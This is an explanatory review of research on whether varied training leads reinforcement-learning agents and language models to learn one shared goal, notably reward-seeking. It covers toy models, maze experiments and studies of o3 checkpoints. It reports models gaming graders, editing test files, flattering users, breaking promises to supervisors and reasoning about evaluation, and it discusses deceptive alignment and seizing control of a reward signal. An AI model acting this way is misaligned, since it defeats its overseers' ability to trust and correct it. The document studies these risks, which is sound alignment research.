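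The argument also leaves open which shared goal the network will learn. If all the cheese is yellow, "go to yellow things" is reinforced just as often as "go to cheese". A maze with a yellow brick in it can separate these two goals. But getting reward is, by definition, reinforced in every environment, so no such level can remove a policy that works out what each level rewards and then does it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that widening a language model's training distribution may not remove reward-seeking for this reason, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that does what its developers intend.

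### One goal or many drives?

An agent that has trained on thousands of games and then wins one it has never seen must have worked out what to aim for. A stored list of targets could explain its success only in familiar games. Some alignment researchers think that winning unfamiliar games requires something that stays the same across all games, from which the agent derives a target for each one. They expect sufficiently varied training to produce a "wrapper-mind", an agent whose every decision serves one fixed goal.

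Critics reply that many separate drives could produce the same behavior. An agent that sees two teams with guns may shoot at the other team because this worked in similar games, not because it has a goal of winning. What counts as winning also differs from game to game, so "winning" may just be our label for the collection of drives. If a game looks like a shooter but rewards players for standing still for 30 seconds, an agent with the single goal of winning has to discover this by trial and error, just as an agent with many drives does.

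An agent that aims to win should stand still as soon as it discovers the rule, while an agent with a drive to shoot may need much more training to lose that drive. But an agent with many drives could also switch quickly if it has learned a general habit of repeating whatever just earned reward.

Another objection is that agents partly choose their own training data. If an agent has bad luck on the left path at a fork, it may turn right from then on and not learn that the left path is usually better. Adding environments does not correct this habit if the agent never tries the alternative.

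The "behavioral selection model" is a framework that covers both pictures. It treats a motivation as something that gains influence over an AI system if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. At least three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward:

- an aim of getting reward, or something closely tied to it
- a long-term goal that gives the system a reason to perform well in training, so that it keeps its influence afterwards
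- a patchwork of drives, each active in certain contexts

These motivations can produce identical behavior in training, so reward alone doesn't select among them. A patchwork is faster because habits don't require reasoning about reward. But like the mouse, it may have no suitable drive in a new environment, so training strengthens whatever more general motivation works there.

On this view, the number of drives a system learns may depend on how many ways its developer assigns reward, rather than on how many environments it trains in. If automated tests grade all of ten thousand programming problems, the system may need only one drive, to pass the tests. This distinction resembles the one between the number of tasks and the task spread in regression.

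The framework also allows for shared goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do about equally well in training. Another would be the aim of having influence after training, which usually calls for the same behavior as seeking reward.

### Turning the argument into a threshold

*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, applies the behavioral selection model to reward-seeking and derives a threshold in the number of environments, N. It is about language models that reason before they act. The post sorts a model's attempts at a task into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it. In all other attempts, it relies on what it has learned about that particular environment. The expected reward is then

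R = p·s + (1 − p)·h

where p is the chance that an attempt is reward-seeking. The "reward-seeking skill" s is the average reward from reward-seeking attempts, and the "local skill" h is the average reward from the others. Suppose that only 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, but they earn 0.5 on average while the others earn 0.1. The expected reward is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.104.

Training can raise this by changing any of the three quantities. To keep them between 0 and 1, one can track their log-odds, such as z = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the chance of reward-seeking, with x and y for the two skills. If training follows the slope of R, they change at these rates:

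- z changes at a·p(1 − p)(s − h)
- x changes at b·p·s(1 − s)
- y changes at c·(1 − p)·h(1 − h)

The constants a, b and c are "learnabilities", which set how fast each quantity responds to training. Reward-seeking becomes more common when it earns more than the alternative, which is when s is greater than h. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Reward-seeking is at a large disadvantage because it starts out rare. With the numbers above and all three learnabilities equal to 1, z grows at about 0.004 and y at about 0.089, so the local skill grows more than 20 times as fast. The local skill usually catches up with the reward-seeking skill before reward-seeking becomes common, and reward-seeking then loses its advantage and stops spreading. As in Nguyen and Reddy's theory of item labelling, one solution can stop another from forming by removing the errors the other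 would have corrected.

Even in a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it has a large enough initial advantage and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves quickly enough to overtake the local skill. One commenter on the post suggested that it might improve quickly because thinking explicitly about reward could lead a model to try effective strategies sooner. The commenter added that environment-specific drives could instead make the best strategies easier to find.

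### How transfer makes the number of environments matter

In the model, training in one environment can also change behavior in others. If a network starts reasoning about the grader more often in one programming task, it may do so a little more in the next. The post calls this transfer, and each of the three quantities has its own transfer strength.

Take N identical environments, with training in each one having a tenth as much effect on every other. The learnability of whatever transfers is then multiplied by

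1 + 0.1(N − 1)

This is 1 for a single environment, 2 for 11 environments and 11 for 101. Without transfer, it stays at 1. If reward-seeking transfers and local skills do not, adding environments therefore has the same effect as making reward-seeking easier to learn in a single environment.

The post defines critical diversity as the smallest N at which reward-seeking wins out after long training. To see how it depends on the starting chance of reward-seeking, take the skills of 0.5 and 0.1 from before, and let only the tendency to seek reward transfer, with a strength of 0.1. Reward-seeking then wins above the following numbers of environments:

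| Starting chance of reward-seeking | Approximate critical diversity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,800 |
| 0.01% | 28,000 |

If the chance p starts at a tenth of its previous value, training needs about ten times as many environments. While p is small, the push toward reward-seeking is roughly proportional to p, so it is also a tenth as strong. The learnability then has to be ten times as high to make up for the weaker push before the local skill catches up.

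*Physics of RL* reports that critical diversity plotted against the starting chance forms a nearly straight line on log-log axes, both for identical environments and for simulated environments that differ from one another. In the simulations, each environment was a random point in space, and nearby environments transferred more to each other. The slope was similar for three ways of scattering the points, two in 4 dimensions and one in 100.

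The simulations don't predict how many environments a real model would need. Each version rescales the distances between environments to bring critical diversity to a convenient size, so only the slopes are informative. Making a table like mine for a real training run would require measurements of all the skills, learnabilities and transfer strengths, which nobody has made.

The total amount of training matters less in this model than in the regression experiments. Dividing a fixed amount of training among more environments slows all three quantities equally, which delays the outcome but doesn't change it. A run could still stop before reaching it.

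### What if ordinary skills transfer too?

If all three quantities transfer equally well between identical environments, adding environments speeds up everything by the same factor and doesn't change which kind of attempt wins. If local skills transfer better than reward-seeking, adding environments makes reward-seeking less likely. The threshold therefore comes from a difference in transfer, not from diversity alone.

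The condition is a little weaker when environments differ. In the simulations, reward-seeking rose with the number of environments as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. Perhaps it was learned in the environments where it helped most and then transferred to those where it helped less.

Much of what a model learns outside reward-seeking also transfers between environments, though the name "local skill" suggests otherwise. A commenter on the post gave arithmetic as an example, since it is useful in many environments and involves no thought about reward. Another commenter agreed that most abstract reasoning skills are like this. A model that becomes generally good at programming could do well in new programming environments without modelling the grader. If so, varied training might favor general competence, and reward-seeking would have an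 advantage only where knowing about the grader adds something that competence does not.

A reward-seeking model may often earn more than one that only does the task well, because it can anticipate graders' mistakes. In the equations, this advantage would be a lasting gap between s and h. But the post assumes that both kinds of attempt can eventually reach a perfect score, so its threshold doesn't depend on flawed graders. Flawed graders would make the case for reward-seeking stronger than it is in the post's equations.

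Transfer might also level off, whereas the formula adds 0.1 for each new environment without limit. If each environment added half as much as the one before, starting from 0.1, the total could never exceed 1.2 times the original learnability. A sufficiently rare form of reasoning would then never replace the separate goals, so critical diversity would not exist.

### Other assumptions and objections

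*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt is one of two kinds, that a single number per environment describes how the model reasons about reward, and that the model trains on all its environments at once, although the post reports similar results for a sequence of increasingly hard environments. It also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help the model when it reasons about reward. This last assumption seems especially doubtful, because a model that has worked out what a grader rewards still has to write the program. The post notes that dropping it would make reward-seeking win more easily.

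A commenter objected that the model has no penalty for keeping skills. If reward-seeking works everywhere and each local skill works in only one place, then keeping one general skill should incur a smaller penalty than keeping hundreds of local ones, and training should arrive at reward-seeking however rare it is at first. But the penalty could have the opposite effect if reward-seeking is useful only in combination with each environment's local skill. Reward-seeking would then add to the penalty, and training may instead improve the local skill. Weight decay is one such penalty in practice, and it lowered the task-diversity threshold in regression. Adding a penalty to this model would probably move critical diversity too, but the direction depends on which case is closer to the truth.

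In a longer exchange about the meaning of "reward-seeking", another commenter imagined an AI system rewarded according to a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The system might seize control of its own reward signal, actually raise the measured quantities by forcing the user to exercise forever, or suggest helpful routines as its designers intended. The commenter asked whether the post was distinguishing the first outcome from the other two.

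The post's author replied that it wasn't, because a reward-seeker could also suggest helpful routines. The author meant to distinguish taking actions that happen to earn reward from thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. The commenter answered that this confuses whether the system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as part of the world it can influence. A system could plan ahead to maximize step counts without considering its grader, or it could tamper with its reward by accident and gradually make a habit of it.

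The distinction between planning and thinking about the grader matters for the threshold because the two might transfer differently. Planning is useful in almost any environment, while thinking about the grader is useful only where the model can learn something about how grading works. If an experiment measures "reward-seeking" without separating the two, researchers could mistake the spread of planning for an interest in reward.

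The distinction is also hard to draw from behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, gives the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests. The command exploits the grader, but the model could be adding it out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a dangerous shared goal has to involve reward. The post describes reward-seeking as necessary for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to protect a different goal. One commenter imagined a system that was meant to promote dumbbells but learned to promote dumbbells with arms attached. It might behave well because good behavior leads to more dumbbells with arms. Another commenter replied that this is ordinary misgeneralization, and that a system can protect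 its goal from training only if it reasons about how training works.

### The advantage of starting first

If a shared goal and a patchwork of drives earn exactly the same reward, a small head start can decide between them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this for a model that chooses among a few options. Training changes the score of each option in proportion to

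(probability of choosing it) × (its reward − the average reward)

When two options earn the same reward, the more probable one gets the bigger update and pulls further ahead. The same holds if the options are motivations instead of actions. In one of Geodesic's simulations, an aligned and a misaligned motivation performed equally well on the training task. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked identical in training, but in each run the motivation that was more common at the start came to dominate.

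A less rewarding option can also lead for a long time. Suppose a model attempts a task honestly 20% of the time, earning 0.8, and cheats 1% of the time, earning 1. Otherwise it fails and earns nothing, so its average reward is 0.17. The update toward each option is proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This gives 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126 for honest attempts and 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.0083 for cheating, so honesty is reinforced about 15 times as strongly despite its lower reward. If training follows the exact gradient, cheating still takes over eventually. In practice, training learns from small random samples of attempts, so runs with the same starting point can end up favoring different options.

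For critical diversity, this means that the starting chance of reward-seeking depends on everything developers do before reinforcement learning, rather than being a fixed property of language models. It also suggests that near the threshold, different runs may reach different outcomes, as they did in the item-labelling experiments. However, Geodesic's model covers only one task, and Geodesic lists the effect of the number and variety of tasks as an open question.

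### Does reward-seeking grow in real training runs?

Two studies found signs of it in OpenAI's o3, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Both examined checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from before any safety training.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) looks at how often a model reasons about grading or oversight beyond the scenario it was given. During training, such reasoning became more common in alignment tests, capability tests and games. In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment environments. One would expect this if reasoning about grading transfers between environments. In one environment, reasoning about grading or oversight rose steadily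 while the total length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

A model that reasons about a grader isn't necessarily guided by the grader's preferences. To test whether it is, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by further training two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task no matter what, and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

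| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew on average across 14 programming tests in which the documents differed on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the differences changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

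These results support two parts of the argument, that reinforcement learning can make reward-seeking more common and that reward-seeking can spread to environments outside training. Neither study varied the number of environments, so the results don't show whether that number matters. Longer training in the same environments could produce the same rise in reward-seeking. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking grows during training whenever N is above critical diversity, so a single run can't show where the threshold is or whether there is one.

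The behavior also depended on context, which fits a patchwork better than a single goal active everywhere. In a question-answering test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that a high score would stop OpenAI from deploying it. Several measures of its awareness of being evaluated rose during training. These measures did not rise in the same way when the model was told that a low score would stop deployment. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. A model might follow habits in ordinary conversation but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

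*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, then fine-tune a small language model to reason this way at a chosen starting rate. They would train it in one environment at a time to measure how fast each skill improves and how much it transfers to the others, then train copies on larger and larger sets of environments. If the paper's model is right, reward-seeking should need a lower starting rate to take over as the sets grow, and the measured transfer strengths should predict how much lower.

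## What have experiments shown about training diversity and learned goals?

An agent can learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one, even from an endless supply of varied levels, if the proxy goal earns full reward in nearly all of them. In the experiments below, the learned goal changed when training included more distinguishing levels, where the two goals earn different reward. With standard training, these had to make up roughly 1% to 10% of the levels, depending on the game. Agents that trained on one goal and then another mostly kept the first and added the second.

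### Many levels, one wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues' coin agent could get past obstacles in levels it had never seen, a skill that deep networks need several thousand training levels to learn in this game. But the coin was at the far right of every training level, so adding more levels like these could not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of running right.

The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels made agents run past it much less often in tests, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further. They conclude that preventing an agent from learning the wrong goal takes a different kind of diversity than teaching it to play well.

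An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some by accident, so they also estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end of a level missed it less often than that, which suggests they were weakly attracted to coins as well as being in the habit of running right. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and found no such attraction, since their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

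The location habit was harder to remove in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and varied the size of that region. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

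Although the cheese is usually not in the corner when the region is larger than one square, a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese, so the habit probably adds only a few steps. Whether an agent learns a proxy goal may depend on how much reward that goal loses in distinguishing levels, as well as on how common those levels are.

In the coin game, Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within only the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level. The two experiments used different games, networks and training methods, so they don't show why one habit was easier to prevent than the other.

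When the cheese is placed within a region of intermediate size during training, an agent can learn both to reach the cheese and to go to the corner. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes an agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five squares. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports the same mixture and tests whether the choice is random. Three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the agent's destination correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The maze therefore partly determines which goal the agent pursues, as with per-environment goals, but here the same two targets recur across mazes.

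### Situations that training leaves out

Training can also lack diversity because every episode ends too soon. Shah and colleagues built a grid world with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

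In one experiment, agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, and all of them were tested on episodes of 200. Some monsters almost always survive the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely see a grid without monsters. In those episodes, always preferring shields earns nearly the same reward as preferring them only while monsters remain.

In the long test episodes, the 25-step agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agent. Its behavior fell between the two goals, since it did not always put shields first. The 100-step agent behaved almost the same as the 200-step agent, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

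More training on short episodes would probably not have helped, because every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving. The reward was also correct throughout, since apples always earned a point and shields never did. The longer episodes added situations in which the two goals require different actions. The experiment tested only three episode lengths, so it shows that the change happens at a length between 25 and 100 steps, but not whether it is sudden.

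Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training but warn that developers would have to anticipate every kind of diversity that matters, because anything that stays fixed in training can become part of the learned goal. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange the meetings the user wants. No number of examples from before the pandemic would reveal the difference.

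### How much can a wrong goal cost in training?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training may not rule out a proxy goal when distinguishing levels are rare. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy's return is its total reward in a level, with later reward counting slightly less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

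Their first theorem says that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. The proof compares this policy with the best one. On non-distinguishing levels, both earn the same return, B. On distinguishing levels, the proxy policy earns at least 0 and the best policy at most 1:

- proxy policy's average return ≥ (1 − α)·B + α·0
- best policy's average return ≤ (1 − α)·B + α·1

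The difference is at most α, so the proxy policy is within ε of the best.

Suppose α = 1% and the best policy earns 0.9 on average in both kinds of maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner also averages 0.9 in 99% of mazes, but earns nothing in the other 1%. Its overall average is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, only 0.009 below the best. Even if the best policy earned 1, failing completely in that 1% of mazes would lower the average by only 0.01. But if the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same mouse earns nothing.

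More generally, if a share β of the levels after training are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy goal lowers the return by more than C in each, then the policy's return is more than βC below the best possible.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of levels. If a program generates a million mazes and 1% are distinguishing, the mouse can fail in all 10,000 of them and lose at most 0.01 of its average return.

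The theorem shows only that training may produce the wrong goal. A mouse that always looks for cheese also comes within ε of the best, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two policies a network is more likely to learn. That depends on what is easy for the network to learn, so finding the actual thresholds requires experiments.

### Measured thresholds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured them in three maze games. In each game, they mixed distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels in a fixed proportion and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training, called domain randomization, draws a fresh batch of levels from this mixture at every step, so the agent has no short list of levels to memorize.

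| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they competently reached the corner or the dish, so they had learned to play the game but with the wrong goal. In Keys and Chests, where opening chests earns the reward, they carried more keys than they needed to open the three chests. The 2% share that worked in the coin game lies between the thresholds in the table.

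The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy's target is in the network's input. The mouse sees a maze as a stack of grids, each showing where one kind of object is. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. With only one grid for the dish, even standard training was fairly robust at small values of α. Adding copies of that grid made the mouse much more likely to learn to seek the dish, although the levels and rewards stayed the same, so a share that is safe in one game may be too small in another.

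Longer training helped a little. With α = 0.1%, mice in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. The theorem suggests this would happen, since more training should bring a policy closer to the best one and so reduce ε. The gains shrank at lower values of α, and even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match the results of most of the alternative methods described below after 200 million.

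The change from one goal to the other can be uneven within a single agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 copies of one maze, with the cheese on a different square in each. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more places, but some still missed it in certain positions. These results show only one training run per setting, so the missed positions might differ in another run.

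### Finding the levels that matter

Rare levels have little effect on the average return, but they can have a large effect on regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return it earns. The corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner. In a maze where it earns nothing but could have earned 0.9, its regret is 0.9, whether such mazes make up half of the training levels or one in a million.

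Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose minimizing the highest regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the levels. They prove in their second theorem that a policy whose highest regret is within ε of the minimum has a return within ε of the best on any mixture of levels. Since the mouse sees the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture. If ε is 0.01, this rules out the corner-seeking mouse, which has a regret of 0.9.

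In practice, a program acts as the adversary. One method keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. If 1% of sampled levels are distinguishing, about 410,000 samples contain enough of them to fill the store. The mouse could then train mainly on levels that the generator rarely produces. As the mouse learns to find the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and other levels replace them.

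A more advanced method also edits the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. This can produce many similar levels from one rare level.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking mice at α = 1%, where standard training failed. The editing method did best when it could calculate each level's highest possible return exactly. In that case, it worked well in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

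These methods can fail in several ways:

- *Distinguishing levels never appear.* At α = 0, the program has nothing to select. Even then, the editing method worked if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.
- *The estimate of regret is wrong.* A program usually can't calculate the best possible return, so it uses the highest return the agent has ever earned in that level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely did well in distinguishing levels by chance, so this figure was too low and their regret looked small. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than standard training.
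- *The program selects hard levels instead.* When Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels for low return rather than high regret, the store filled with impossible mazes, about 80% of it in most cases. The mouse can't earn any reward in these mazes, so it learns nothing from them.

The approach also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. If a developer has never thought about a situation, the reward there may be wrong, and training on it more often would reinforce the wrong behavior more strongly.

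### Training on one goal and then another

In all the experiments so far, one goal was correct throughout training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when the rewarded goal changes. Their agents moved through small, randomly generated mazes to reach an object with one of three colors and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal, while others trained on one goal and then a second, with 3 million steps for each.

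This gave 108 agents, or 298 including those that trained with an unrewarded object also in the maze. Brown and Young then had every agent choose between two objects, testing 276 pairs for 100 episodes each. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had trained to reach.

Training did not require an agent's choices between objects to be consistent, but they mostly were. The researchers gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, where a larger gap between two scores means a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted its preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

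Agents still preferred features of their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to seek crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Agents trained on more distinct colors and shapes also pursued more kinds of object. Longer training could explain some of this effect, since only the agents with two goals, which trained for longer, could have encountered more than two features.

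When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than usual. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This supports part of the argument for shared goals, because training reinforced the shared feature twice. But the agent still valued diamonds as much as before, so the shared feature did not replace the old one.

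It is also hard to predict which feature will matter most. These agents usually relied more on shape than color. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

### Why agents add goals instead of replacing them

Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model. Each color and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a certain level. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

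Suppose all features start at 0, gain value at the same rate and stop when the goal's total value reaches 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
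| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both goals mixed together | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the two goals share no features, the order makes no difference in this model, because the value of one goal doesn't affect how much the other needs to gain. Consistent with this, Brown and Young saw strong effects of order only when the goals shared a feature.

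The agents keep seeking diamonds because nothing in the second stage discourages it. When the maze contains only a red cross, an agent that seeks both crosses and diamonds earns as much reward as one that seeks only crosses, so the second stage has no levels that distinguish between them. The agents therefore accumulated goals under conditions that made this easy, and they might have dropped the first goal if pursuing it had reduced their reward.

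The researchers compared their full model with one that uses only the last stage of training and one that leaves out the order of the stages. They measured the mismatch between each model's predictions and the agents' choices, where random guessing scores 0.368. The full model scored 0.151, the last-stage model 0.204 and the model without order 0.153. Early training therefore matters, but the order of the stages explains little of the overall variation. The experiment used one network design and one run for each training history. It also used at most two stages, so order could matter more in longer sequences.

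The table's last row gives values for training on a mixture, calculated from the simplified rule because Brown and Young did not train agents this way. In a mixture, the agent keeps returning to both goals while the value of red is still growing. Red therefore gains some of the value that each shape would otherwise have gained, and neither shape has the advantage of being learned first.

The difference grows with the number of goals. With ten red objects of different shapes, training on a mixture gives red a value of 1.82 and each shape only 0.18, so the agent would go for almost anything red. Training on the objects one at a time gives red a value of almost 2, but the first shape still has a value of 1 and the second 0.5, while the tenth has almost none. In a mixture of N objects, each shape's value is 2/(N + 1), which shrinks steadily as N grows, with no threshold. The main version of the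 toy model behind critical diversity also trains on all its environments at once, so agents trained in stages don't test it directly.

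## Does the task threshold carry over to goals?

Most of the conditions behind the task threshold can also hold for goals, so a shared goal could replace per-environment goals once an agent trains in enough environments. We could use such a threshold to predict when a shared goal forms, but not which goal it would be. An agent can also become generally skilled without any fixed goal. No goal experiment so far has varied the number of environments while keeping the rest of the training the same, so we don't yet know whether the threshold exists.

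### What corresponds to what

| Tasks | Goals |
|---|---|
| M training tasks | N training environments |
| Recognize the task and use its stored solution | Recognize the environment and pursue its stored target |
| Work out the task from the examples | Pursue one goal in every environment |
| Training loss | Reward |

The third row is the weakest match. Ridge regression works out a new vector from each sequence. A mouse that looks for cheese in every maze has one fixed target, so it is more like a network whose training tasks all have the same vector. A closer counterpart of ridge regression is a policy that works out what to pursue in each environment, such as seeking reward or following written instructions.

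The analogy therefore supports two predictions. If every environment rewards the same thing, training in many of them could produce one fixed target. If they reward different things, no fixed target works in all of them, so a general solution has to determine the target from the situation.

### Does a stored goal earn more reward?

In regression, the network moves toward ridge above the threshold even though dMMSE has a lower training loss. A stored goal may have no such advantage in training. If the cheese is always in its usual place and the mouse can see the whole maze, going to the stored place earns the same reward as looking for the cheese.

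In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the evidence for memorizing is proportional to the difference in loss. Here that difference is zero, so only complexity matters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each stored target takes 20 bits, including the means to recognize its maze, and that the shared goal of looking for cheese takes 500. The list of targets is then simpler than the shared goal only if there are fewer than 25 mazes. Longer training would not move this threshold, because the difference in loss would stay at zero. This is only a rough guide, since the formula describes networks that predict, while an agent's own choices affect what it trains on.

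A small difference in reward between the stored target and the shared goal would change the prediction. If the mouse sees only nearby squares, remembering where the cheese is saves it a search, so the stored target yields slightly more reward and the shared goal should be transient. If the cheese sometimes moves within a familiar maze, the stored target yields less reward, and the mouse should end up with the shared goal even with few mazes.

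Something like the first case happens with skills. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning in 1,516 environments. Its pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and then levelled off, while its reward in the training environments kept rising. The model apparently kept learning things that helped only in those environments. In transient generalization the held-out score later falls, but here it did not. The initial gain was also too small to be statistically significant.

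### Does each environment add to the cost?

The task threshold depends on memorizing becoming slower or harder as tasks are added, but a stored target takes up little room. Specifying one square in a maze of 169 takes about 7.4 bits, compared with about 80 bits for an eight-number regression vector stored to two decimal places. Brown and Young's maze agents had 4.8 million weights, which could hold over two million such targets at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers. A goal threshold is therefore more likely to come from the time it takes to learn the targets than from a lack of room for them.

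Targets may also repeat across mazes. If a thousand mazes use only ten cheese locations, the mouse needs ten targets and a way to sort the mazes into ten groups. The number of distinct targets could then matter more than N.

An agent with a separate goal for each environment must also recognize which environment it is in, but an agent with one shared goal may need to do this too. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the same observation requires incompatible actions in two environments, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that observation. For example, two mazes may contain identical-looking junctions, with the cheese to the left in one and to the right in the other. A mouse that sees only the junction must remember which maze it is in, even though it wants cheese in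 both. So finding a circuit that recognizes mazes doesn't show that the network stores a separate goal for each.

### Does a shared goal transfer?

In the toy model behind critical diversity, adding environments favors reward-seeking only if reward-seeking transfers well enough compared with local skills. Some tendencies spread between very different environments. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model trained to exploit flawed rewards in three areas: flattering users, padding answers and gaming code tests. Training on code tests alone raised the flattery rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on flattery alone raised the rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

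Training in all three areas had a stronger effect than training in any one, as expected if diversity favors a shared tendency. But two levels of diversity, one area and three, are too few to reveal a threshold. A tendency to cheat can also spread as a habit, even if the model doesn't have the goal of getting reward.

How well such tendencies transfer depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried a tendency to cheat from one problem to another much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. Højmark and colleagues found a similar contrast between two models that had learned to cheat by editing the files that test their code. They measured how far each model's coding style followed what it believed the grader preferred. After the models learned to cheat,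 this effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. If critical diversity exists, it could therefore differ greatly between models trained in the same environments.

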